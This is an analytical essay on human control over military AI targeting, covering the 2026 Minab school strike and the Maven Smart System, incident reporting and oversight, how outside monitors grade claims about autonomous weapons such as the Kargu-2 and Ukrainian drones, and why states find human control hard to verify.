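On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. But in March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that US Central Command had hit the school by mistake, using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to press reports collected in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

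Sources differ on the number of dead. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the fullest account of the inquiry, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab counted 156, including 120 students, 26 teachers and an unborn child. The Week reported at least 175 in March. Other Iranian claims ranged from 168 to 180. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), an Iranian-American journalist said that only sources tied to the Iranian government had confirmed any number.

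The error began with an outdated label. Until 2015 the school grounds belonged to a naval base next door. Satellite images show walls between the two sites by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main database that officers use for targeting. As a result, the people choosing targets could not see a record that could have led them to question the label.

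The Pentagon had published no findings on the Iran school strike by mid-October, though Hegseth had promised in March, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." Officials told reporters that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. Most of what outsiders know about it therefore comes from anonymous officials.

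Those officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System. The site was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. Some staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that neither the data nor the task of finding flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that searches the intelligence for errors human reviewers may have missed.

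If the officials are right, over-reliance on software contributed to the strike. Their account does not show that AI misidentified the school, since the wrong label was older than the target list. It also does not show that people making the list by hand would have left the site off. The expectation that Maven would catch stale data looks most like erosion of human control. People stopped checking for stale data because they thought Maven did it, although nobody is known to have given Maven that task.

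Other checks disappeared because of decisions made openly. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so skipping one broke no rule. A review might not have caught the mistake.

Several records would settle most of what remains in dispute:

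- The history of the target's database entry, with the date of each check, would show whether anyone had looked at a new image after the walls went up.
- Maven's logs would show whether software or a person moved the site onto the list for the first day, and what evidence officers saw beside it.
- Approval records would show who reviewed the site, for how long, and which files they opened.
- Training materials and internal messages would show what staff had learned about Maven's ability to detect old data.

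The case also suggests a weakness in one proposed rule. A House bill would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The site in Minab might not have counted as AI-generated, because its label came from an ordinary intelligence database. Even if it had, an officer could have met the requirement by checking the same database, a non-AI source that was wrong. A better rule would require recent evidence from a source that had no part in the original recommendation.

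### Who should see the records and who could suspend a system

A unit's commander needs to see the log every week to notice when reviews are getting shorter. But the commander may have demanded more targets, so someone outside that chain of command should have access to the same raw entries. In the United States, this could be the Pentagon's testing office or its inspector general. Congressional committees could see classified summaries and ask for individual entries. The public could see yearly totals, such as the number of recommendations, rejections and confirmed errors, without learning about particular targets.

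The Minab inquiry is less independent than this. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the investigation into his own command's strike, although the officer leading it came from outside the command. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and two other agencies started a broader review of the war in June, according to *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026). These inspectors are better placed to ask why the checks failed, but the defense secretary can legally block some of the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries on national security grounds.

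Access to records achieves little if nobody who sees them can act. An operator should be able to stop an attack, and a commander should be able to stop using a system in their unit. A third official, who is not responsible for meeting operational goals, should be able to withdraw a faulty version from the whole force. Civil aviation regulators have a similar power to ground every aircraft of one type. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, Chinese and European regulators grounded the model before the regulator in the United States, Boeing's home country, did. When more than one authority has the power to act, others can step in if one hesitates.

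Suspending targeting software is harder because a force may no longer be able to work without it. If 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000, switching it off during a war would leave the army almost unable to find targets. That makes complete suspension unlikely even when it is justified. More limited steps are easier, such as returning to the previous version, raising the minimum score or capping the number of recommendations per shift. The armed force should also regularly practise working without the system.

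Some suspensions could be automatic. For example, the rules might halve the number of recommendations whenever reviewers catch fewer than 60 percent of seeded errors, until a senior officer signs an order that restores the full number. The officer might sign at once, and in an emergency that might be right, but the order would record who made the decision.

### How reporting fails

All these arrangements depend on people reporting facts that may harm them. A unit that writes its own incident reports can describe a wrong target as a valid one where civilians were unexpectedly present. Investigators from the same service may also be too lenient. In March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The army concluded that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent loss of life, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.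 A major who survived the attack told Congress that commanders had ignored warnings and had no proper plan against drones. The major may be mistaken, but outsiders can't easily judge, because the army has not published the report and the copy CBS saw was heavily redacted.

Classification is sometimes necessary, since a log entry could reveal an informant or a sensor's weakness, but it can also protect officials from embarrassment. A deadline for disclosure helps only if officials cannot postpone its start. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the Minab report within 30 days of its completion. An inquiry that stays "all but complete" would never trigger that deadline, so a fixed date, with an interim report if necessary, would be stronger.

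The most difficult problem is that punishment discourages reporting. If an officer loses her post for reporting that she nearly approved a school as a target, her colleagues will learn to say nothing. Civil aviation faced the same problem. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about when to descend. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

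America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA began receiving the reports in 1976. Its analysts remove the names before sharing what they learn. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

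An armed force could copy most of this. A body with no power over reviewers' careers could collect their reports, remove the names and send warnings to every unit that uses the same software. Protection would cover near misses and honest mistakes caught in time, but it should not cover a strike that killed civilians, since victims and courts have a claim to know who was responsible.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots have a strong reason to report danger because they can die in a crash, while a targeting officer is usually far from the people she might kill by mistake. Pilots also generally know when they have nearly crashed, but a reviewer who approves the wrong house as a target may never find out, so voluntary reports would miss the errors that nobody noticed.

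The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. If a unit has 40 near misses in a year and its members report a quarter of them, there are ten reports. If trust improves the next year and they report half of 30 near misses, the number of reports rises to 15 although the unit has become safer. A commander who treats the increase as a failure will soon get fewer reports. Seeded-error tests can help interpret the count. If reports fall while reviewers miss more planted errors, people have probably stopped noticing problems or stopped reporting them.

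## Monitoring by journalists, researchers and campaigners

Journalists, researchers and campaigners can study what companies sell, what officials say, what soldiers tell reporters and what remains of a weapon after it explodes, but they cannot read a unit's decision logs or plant errors in its exercises. Their sources show fairly well what machines can do, but seldom what people still decide. Outsiders can therefore wrongly conclude that a new feature has reduced human control, or fail to notice when control declines without any new feature.

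### The AutoNorms project

From 2020 to 2025, Ingvild Bode led AutoNorms, a project at the University of Southern Denmark that studied military practice in the United States, China, Russia and Japan without access to classified records. *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms* describes Bode's plan to combine a database of weapons, interviews, observation of meetings, image analysis and surveys of public attitudes. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) reports that the team also read company brochures and compared military systems with civilian ones.

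After cataloguing air defence systems, Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) lists each weapon's range, flight time, sensors, warhead and targets, with separate entries for software that helps it fly, software that helps it attack, and the operator's role. The separation is useful because a drone that navigates to a town by itself does not necessarily choose what to hit there.

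A catalogue can show how weapons change over decades. Early loitering munitions were large and hunted radars, while many designs since the early 2010s are small enough for infantry to carry. Fourteen of the 24 munitions in the catalogue can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, who are easier for software to misidentify than radar signals are. Neither this catalogue nor the air defence one can show how soldiers use a weapon. Monitors should save copies of datasets as well as directives, because datasets can also disappear. Bode and Watts note that Arizona State University has removed Heather Roff's dataset of 284 weapons, which was once available there.

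### What each source is good for

**Manufacturers' material** is specific and usually dated, so it is a good record of what a company claimed and when, but it tends to overstate autonomy. Bode and Watts quote evidence to the House of Lords that makers "play up the sophistication and autonomy of their products in marketing" and play them down before bodies such as the United Nations. Michael Horowitz adds that the advertised autonomy often only steers a drone towards a target that a person has identified. Bode and Watts still prefer material from makers and ministries to media reports, which may contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. That preference is sensible for a drone's weight or range, but riskier for autonomy, which makers have the strongest reason to misrepresent.

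A manual is better evidence of the operator's task because it is written for people who have to use the weapon. It can show which button the operator presses and what happens if the radio link fails. However, it describes the correct procedure, which a tired crew may not follow, and a leaked copy may be out of date.

**Officials** know the rules of engagement and can correct a journalist's mistake, but they have reasons to understate how autonomous their systems are. Bode observed that Russian diplomats still questioned whether autonomous weapons existed, while reports indicated that Russian companies were developing them. Officials can also mislead with a true statement. For example, when asked about its leaked targeting doctrine, the Pentagon promised that humans would be involved in "critical" decisions.

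**Interviews and closed meetings** can reveal unwritten practices. Bode's team attended UN talks for years and was eventually invited to meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it. People speak more freely there, but readers cannot judge a speaker's motives or tell whether two claims came from the same person. A researcher who depends on invitations may also hesitate to offend her hosts. Bode publicly favours binding international law, and she and Watts published the loitering munitions report in collaboration with Article 36. Readers can take this into account, and anyone can download the catalogue and check its entries.

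**Civilian technology** can help monitors understand military AI because companies document it more openly and much of it works in the same way. Studies of self-driving cars have found that even a change in the weather can make their behaviour hard to predict, which is a reason to doubt a manufacturer's promise that similar software will recognise a lorry through smoke. The comparison can understate the military risk, because a battlefield is less orderly than a motorway and enemies try to deceive the sensors. It can also overstate the risk, because an army, unlike a carmaker, can confine its system to a small area without civilians.

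Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent. Ten articles that repeat one company's statement amount to one source. Comparing a brochure with a piece of wreckage, or an official's account with a soldier's, works better because the people who provide them have different reasons to mislead. Bode told Ruigrok that she was surprised by how much her team could learn this way, even though it could not watch military exercises.

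### A rule for grading claims

Many disputes about autonomous weapons arise because someone treats evidence of what a machine can do as evidence of what soldiers did with it. A monitor can avoid this mistake by giving each claim one of four grades.

| Grade | Evidence required | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability advertised | A dated brochure, video or official statement | Whether the function exists and works |
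| Capability fitted | An independent examination of the hardware and software, or an independent trial | Whether anyone switched it on |
| Capability used | A log from a particular attack, data from the wreckage, or matching accounts from independent witnesses | What the operator knew and decided |
| Human role documented | Records showing who chose the target, with what information, and who could still stop the attack | Whether other attacks went the same way |

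The monitor gives each claim the highest grade its evidence supports. Brochures cannot prove use, however many she collects. The same rule applies to denials, so a company's statement that its drone cannot attack on its own counts only as advertised until somebody examines the drone.

The 2003 Tornado shootdown reaches the highest grade because British investigators published what the Patriot crew saw, how long it had and what its orders allowed. The officers' accounts of Lavender come close, since several people described their own work in similar terms, but no logs have confirmed them. To show erosion, an outsider would need evidence of the human role from at least two dates. Such evidence is rare, so a trend in advertised or fitted capabilities is usually a reason to investigate rather than proof of erosion.

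### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts mentioned it in a 548-page report on the war in Libya, and within weeks several news outlets were suggesting that a robot had hunted down people by itself for the first time. The panel's wording is less definite than many summaries, including one by Bode and Watts, which say the panel alleged an attack without immediate human supervision.

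Rešlová reproduces the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross website. It describes a March 2020 offensive by forces loyal to the Government of National Accord against those of General Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", of which it named the Kargu-2 as an example, hunted down convoys and retreating fighters, as did other loitering munitions. The panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

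The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon hit whom. A drone that does not require a link may still have had one, and an operator could have chosen the target before losing contact. The word "find" suggests that the drone could search for a target itself, but the panel did not say which mode the soldiers used in any attack.

It is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that one did. A Verge article, which Rešlová also reprints, says that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties", but in the panel's text that phrase follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems and seems to refer to them. The attackers were using howitzers and rockets too, so even a confirmed death would be hard to attribute to one weapon.

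News reports left out some of this uncertainty. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone that "can select and engage targets on its own" had attacked soldiers in the Libyan war. Strictly, this means only that the drone had that capability and was used in an attack, but many readers will have understood that it chose the soldiers itself. The next line began with "If confirmed", but a reader who shares only the first sentence omits that caveat.

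The manufacturer, STM, called the Kargu-2 an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" in a 2018 video. After the UN report, it dropped "autonomous" and wrote that the operator fully performs the strike. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". Bode and Watts think STM changed its language but probably not the technology. The timing supports them, although nobody has published a comparison of the software. Even the 2018 video was ambiguous, because it offered "fire-and-forget" attacks after someone entered the target's coordinates, so a person would still choose at least the place.

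In the Turkish government's denial, reported in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order. A rule in the Turkish armed forces does not establish what soldiers in Libya did.

The claim that a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously therefore remains at the first grade. The drone may well have had the function, since STM still advertises automatic target recognition, but the company has not published the specifications. Zachary Kallenborn thinks the panel "heavily implies" that machine learning was involved in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London, whose reading is closer to the panel's text, says the drone could be used autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was."

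Better evidence would be the mode setting in the drone's memory, a recording of its radio link or testimony from its operator. A video would not help much because, as Kallenborn says, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

Knowing how a sensor works can sometimes help monitors judge whether a weapon found its target autonomously or an operator guided it there. In 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly used a Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, to hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers, killing seven people. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* cites this strike as a combat use of a weapon that has an autonomous anti-radar mode. That mode homes in on radar signals, which a bus does not normally emit, so an operator probably guided the Harop to it.

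### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone in the last stretch of its flight, when Russian jamming often cuts the operator's link. The best public description comes from Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* retells an interview he gave to Business Insider in August 2026. The operator finds a target through the drone's camera and marks it. The software then follows the target and corrects the drone's course. If the link fails, the drone continues without the operator.

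Under the American directive, such a drone is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. But once the link fails, the operator can no longer call off the attack. This matters more the farther the drone is from its target at that point. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72. If better cameras let operators mark targets from farther away, people have more time to walk into the blast area, but the drone is still officially semi-autonomous. The time between the operator's last view and the impact would therefore be a good indicator for journalists to ask about.

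Zhluktenko said that all the systems now in the field largely keep a human in the loop. He has relevant experience, but he works for an army that has an interest in reassuring its allies, and "largely" allows for exceptions. His account is good evidence that soldiers use terminal guidance, but his description of the human role is undocumented because no public logs show who marked which target.

Retelling a claim can also change how much autonomy it attributes to a weapon. In UNIAN's account, the Ukrainian defence ministry says that the guidance system on a drone called LITAVR "identifies the target" and steers to it. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, based on the same interview, says that it identifies the *selected* target. "Selected" means that the software follows a human choice, while UNIAN's wording leaves open whether the software makes that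 choice itself. A monitor would have to check the ministry's statement, and should count the two articles as one source.

Other reports suggest that some drones do more than follow a mark:

- In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in lorries and said that it hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the airbases in advance, but software apparently made the final recognition.
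- An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that an operator can guide a drone to an area, after which it searches for and identifies a target by itself. If nobody has picked out the target, this is autonomous under the American definition. The article, from September 2026, does not establish how often it happens.
- Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, already without the operator"), quotes praise for AI that puts a square around a target from a kilometre away, when "you may not even see" it yourself. An operator who accepts the square has formally selected the target, but may only be approving the machine's choice.

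These accounts do not necessarily contradict Zhluktenko, because Ukraine uses many kinds of drone, and he may consider a human to be in the loop if they choose the area.

A report about a Russian drone shows why the grades should stay separate. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. This is strong evidence that the drone was fitted with object recognition, although it comes from one side in the war. The hardware and code alone do not show that the function was on during the attack, or that no operator had marked the target. A stored record of the last seconds of flight might show whether either was true.

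It is therefore plausible that Ukrainian operators are making fewer decisions per attack than in 2025, but public evidence does not establish this. UNIAN lists fewer decisions for each operator among the attractions of autonomy, along with letting one person run many drones. Such a change would be open delegation if Ukraine announced it and set limits, but erosion if the number of drones per operator rose while officials kept saying that a human selects every target.

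### Attention after harm

Bode told Ruigrok that after major failures in air defence, such as shooting down friendly aircraft, more people often spoke up and more reports appeared on how the systems worked. Public attention therefore usually comes only after someone has died, too late to warn of the failure.

How much outsiders learn about a failure also depends on who died. An allied air force or a country that has lost an airliner can demand answers from a government, but the family of a man killed because a drone misidentified him as a soldier usually cannot, and may never learn that software was involved. Outsiders who study only famous failures will know most about errors that harmed people with influential governments, and very little about the years in which operators quietly stopped checking the software's output. Witnesses may be willing to talk for only a few weeks after a failure,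 so outsiders can make better use of that time if they already have dated copies of what officials said about the human role.

Campaigns have so far had a clearer effect on language than on practice. They brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the UN talks, and attention to Libya apparently led STM to rewrite its marketing. Bode and Watts interpret the rewrite as an attempt to limit reputational damage. If they are right, public pressure made STM's brochures less informative without giving operators any more control.

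Protests by Google's staff had a more tangible result. In 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. But the Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, and Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it.

Surveys show that the public dislikes autonomous weapons, but they don't show that this dislike restrains anyone. The polling company Ipsos surveyed people in up to 28 countries in 2017, 2018 and 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Bode and Watts report that opposition was stable. Ipsos published the last results in February 2021, a month before the UN panel's report, so they cannot show whether the news from Libya changed public opinion. The surveys also asked about autonomous weapons, and someone who opposes those might accept software that recommends targets to an officer, without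 knowing how little time the officer has to review them.

### Killer robots and decision-support systems

Bode has argued for years, for example in a lecture announced in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode* (2021), that the debate centres on future weapons and overlooks those already in service. In the E-International Relations article, she and Hendrik Huelss cite a count of at least 154 weapon systems in which autonomous features support targeting. They argue that human control over these systems is already at risk, long before a machine attacks without anyone's involvement.

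The record of the debate partly supports them. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report described the few seconds available to air defence operators, but according to Bode and Watts, later discussions mostly passed over air defence systems.

This shows neglect, but not that the focus on killer robots caused it. Without the campaign against killer robots, diplomats might have paid no attention to human control. Alarm about autonomous weapons also gave journalists a vocabulary for questioning other military AI. Decision-support systems have had much more coverage since the 2024 reports on Lavender, and in 2026 a House committee proposed bringing them under the Pentagon's directive. Bode herself told Ruigrok in April 2026 that headlines now covered AI in military decision-making more broadly. A researcher could test whether killer robots diverted attention from other systems by counting how often news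 reports and UN statements mention each kind of system, year by year.

The diversion still matters in individual stories. A reporter who asks whether a weapon is fully autonomous is likely to get a truthful "no" that ends the conversation. The reporter would learn more by asking how many targets an officer approved and rejected last week, and what she could see when she decided.

### Whistleblowers and the risks of disclosure

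Only insiders can answer those questions with figures, and many would risk their careers or their freedom by doing so. American law protects members of the armed forces from reprisals when they lawfully report to Congress or an inspector general, but it does not protect anyone who gives classified documents to a journalist. In 2021 a court sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for leaking documents about drone strikes to a reporter.

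These protections are poorly suited to gradual erosion. When a soldier reports to a superior instead, the law mainly covers evidence of wrongdoing, such as lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to the public. An officer who notices that her colleagues spend half as long on each target as they did last year may have no violation to report. Protection would be more useful if it expressly covered a decline in human review. She would also need somewhere outside her chain of command to take a classified complaint. The complaint should have a deadline for an answer, because people who get no response are more likely to go to the press.

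Anonymity protects sources who go to the press, but it weakens their evidence. Readers of +972's reports on Lavender cannot check whether an officer had a grudge or saw only a small part of the work. Reporters can partly make up for this by confirming each source's role, interviewing sources separately and stating which claims come from a single source.

Disclosure can also endanger people. An enemy who knows which shapes a drone's software looks for can build better decoys, a countermeasure that LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses. Knowing the exact score at which software recommends a target could help a militant stay below it. Publishing details of an intelligence source could get an informant killed.

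Most of what an outside monitor needs is less sensitive. Bode and Watts ask states to reveal more about the quality of human control and how they train operators. An army could also publish the previous year's average review time, rejection rate and number of drones per operator. These figures still carry some risk, since an enemy who learned that reviewers were overloaded might flood them with false signals. The delay in publication would reduce that risk. Before publishing a leaked document, a journalist can ask the armed force which details would endanger someone, and leave those out. If officials say all of it is dangerous, she can ask how an enemy would use specific details, such as last year's average review time.

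## Competition and what states could verify about each other

An army that published its officers' average review time would tell its rivals how long those officers take to decide. If a rival's software can decide in ten seconds, the army's generals may want to drop the review, and the rival's generals may have dropped theirs for the same reason. The two states could agree to keep people in control, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

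### The competition argument

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human review of every strike or remove it. The table gives invented scores for the four outcomes, with A's score first. Higher scores are better.

| | B keeps human review | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A removes it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its review, A scores 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. If B removes its review, A scores 2 by removing its own and 1 by keeping it. A gains a point by removing its review in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 2 although both could have had 3 by keeping their reviews. Their gains in speed cancel out, but both hit more wrong targets, and a false alarm can start a battle before anyone has checked it.

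Fujimoto and Benz make a similar argument without numbers. They add that a military leader who refuses to adopt a superior system may look irresponsible. Each state might therefore do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, even if it does not trust those people. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 also gives rivals' progress in AI as a reason the United States may need completely autonomous systems.

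The argument assumes that speed affects who wins, which is true when intercepting an incoming missile but not when attacking a weapons store that will still be there tomorrow. It also assumes that mistakes harm the side that makes them less than speed helps it. In the table, a side always gains one point by removing the review. If shooting down its own aircraft and losing allies took away more than one point, that side would do better to keep the review whatever its rival did.

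The argument also assumes that neither side can see what the other has done and respond in time. Suppose that the two states face the same choice every year, and that each government values a point next year at 80 percent of a point this year. If both keep human review for good, each collects a total worth 15 points. Now suppose that A secretly removes its review, and that B permanently removes its own once it notices. A's total is 12 if B notices after one year, 14.9 after three years and 15.9 after four, so A gains by cheating only if B takes at least four years to notice. Faster detection can therefore make an agreement worth keeping even for governments that do not trust each other.

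Competition explains less of the known erosion than the table might suggest. The US Army reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews between the two wars with Iraq because it trusted the system, not because it had to keep up with a faster Iraqi one. The officers who described Lavender said that their own superiors were demanding more targets. In Ukraine, the pressure comes from jamming. Even if Russia kept a person in control of every drone, Ukraine would still want drones that can finish an attack after losing their link. An agreement on human control would leave all these pressures in place.

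### The case for accepting less control

Some weapons are useful only if people give up part of their control. The Phalanx is the clearest case. Michael Horowitz told Schneider that jamming creates another. Ukrainian engineers tried replacing drones' radio links with fibre-optic cables several kilometres long, but a cable can break or an enemy can cut it. Horowitz calls terminal guidance "an absolute necessity" for forces fighting through heavy jamming. Some drones with terminal guidance software also carry a library of the targets they may hit.

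He also points to decades of experience with automatic weapons and to the accuracy of guided ones. In his view, an autonomous weapon is ready when it works at least as well as the weapons already in service. He adds that American policy and law require a human to be responsible for any use of force, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. Even the UN General Assembly, in a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians better "in certain circumstances".

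The argument from jamming is convincing for a drone whose operator has already marked a target, because the operator loses only the chance to call off the attack near the end. It is weaker for a drone that searches a wide area for anything in its target library, because no person has seen the target, and the drone's usefulness under jamming does not make its choices safer.

The decades of use offer limited reassurance, because much of the experience comes from guns that defend ships at sea, with few civilians nearby. The Patriot also shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Accuracy is a benefit, but it measures only how close a weapon lands to the point someone aimed at. The missiles that hit the school in Minab seem to have landed where their users intended. Better guidance would not have saved the children, because the mistake was in the choice of target.

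Ramos (2026), a former American platoon leader, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace, but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, he describes a 27-hour battle in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded.

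Ramos's story supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. It shows that a person with good information can be wrong, and he accepts that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions between his sources. That is a good reason to let machines inform the decision, but one human mistake cannot show that humans decide better than machines. The sky is also less simple than he suggests, since the Vincennes and Patriot crews made their mistakes in airspace that warplanes shared with airliners or friendly aircraft. A state that accepts less control should therefore set limits based on what else is likely to be nearby, and announce them so that others can notice when they change.

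### Why human control is hard to verify

Suppose states A and B agree to keep a person in control of every attack, and inspectors from B visit one of A's drone units. They find the drones in manual mode, but an hour after they leave, a soldier switches the drones to automatic. If the agreement bans the automatic mode altogether, A can delete the software before the visit and reinstall it overnight. The inspectors could guard against this by repeatedly comparing the software on every drone with an approved copy, but A would fear that they were also learning how to deceive the drones.

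Even a perfect check of the software would not show how carefully people use it. B's inspectors would need the unit's logs or the results of its seeded-error tests to judge that, and many armies would hesitate to show those even to their own parliaments.

Nuclear inspectors had an easier task, partly because they could measure things that a software update cannot change, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by their neutrons without much disruption to the missile unit. States also used satellites and electronic surveillance to check on each other. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all these methods rely on physical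 measurements that trained experts can confirm independently.

Nothing similar exists for AI. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz write that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. They also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who say AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways: private companies lead its development, it needs no comparable physical infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

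Biological weapons may be a closer comparison. The convention that bans them still has no formal verification system after decades of talks. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the difficulty of separating peaceful research from military work. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Good measurements do not guarantee an agreement, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

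Inspectors might measure computing power. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is more closely linked to risk in military AI than in AI generally, and they propose research to test this. If they are right, states could monitor the computers armed forces use to develop their models. That might reveal a large system for planning operations, but it would probably miss a drone's target-recognition software, which can run on a small onboard computer.

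Inspectors could also count operators. If a control room has 20 consoles and directs 400 drones at once, each operator is responsible for an average of 20 drones. If inspectors later found 800 drones and the same 20 consoles, that would be evidence of declining control. A could fill the room with extra staff for the visit, and the count would not measure how well they work. But it would put an upper limit on how much attention each drone could get, and A could not raise that limit with a software update.

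### What each proposal would reveal

Fujimoto and Benz summarise three recommendations from a 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues: ban the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement, agree on levels of autonomy, and make states more open about their current and planned weapons. A ban would give states grounds to accuse each other of violations, but no way to verify them. Agreed levels would make declarations comparable, so that "supervised" meant the same thing in Russian and American declarations. Greater openness would reveal which weapons have an autonomous mode, but not how often soldiers use it, unless the declarations also covered use.

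Confidence-building measures require less of states than arms control does. Arms control limits or reduces weapons, while these measures aim to lower the risk of war through openness and cooperation. Michael Horowitz and colleagues proposed them for military AI in 2020. Fujimoto and Benz say it may be too early for arms control because governments are still working out what they want from AI. They present confidence-building measures as another Cold War tool.

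How much such measures achieve depends on what the rivals want. If a state scores 2 instead of 4 for being the only one to remove human review, because the resulting mistakes are so damaging, each state would prefer to keep its review as long as the other did. It would remove review only for fear that the other would, and honest information could reduce that fear. But if being the only one to remove review still scores 4, a state that intends to cheat also has a reason to offer reassurance, so only information that is hard to fake would help.

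The easiest first step would be exchanging policies and review procedures. Each state could hand over its directive on autonomous weapons, describe how its lawyers review them and list the changes that trigger a new review. A rival could then see whether the rules mention operators and compare each new edition with the last. The rival would not learn whether officers follow the rules or what a classified annex adds. The United States already publishes its directive, so an exchange would reveal more about China and Russia.

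States could prevent an accident from starting a war by notifying each other of incidents. If one of state A's drones crosses the border and kills state B's soldiers, A could immediately tell B that it had not ordered the attack. Fujimoto and Benz cite the researcher Chris Meserole's warning that such a crisis would be very hard to calm if B mistook the accident for aggression. Governments usually resolve misunderstandings by presenting evidence until both sides accept an explanation, but A may not know why its software failed and so cannot promise that the failure will not happen again. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want states to agree, before they deploy the weapons, on how to communicate about such failures. Notifications would mostly cover incidents that the other side would notice anyway. They would not reveal near misses at home, and a state could blame software for an attack it had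 ordered.

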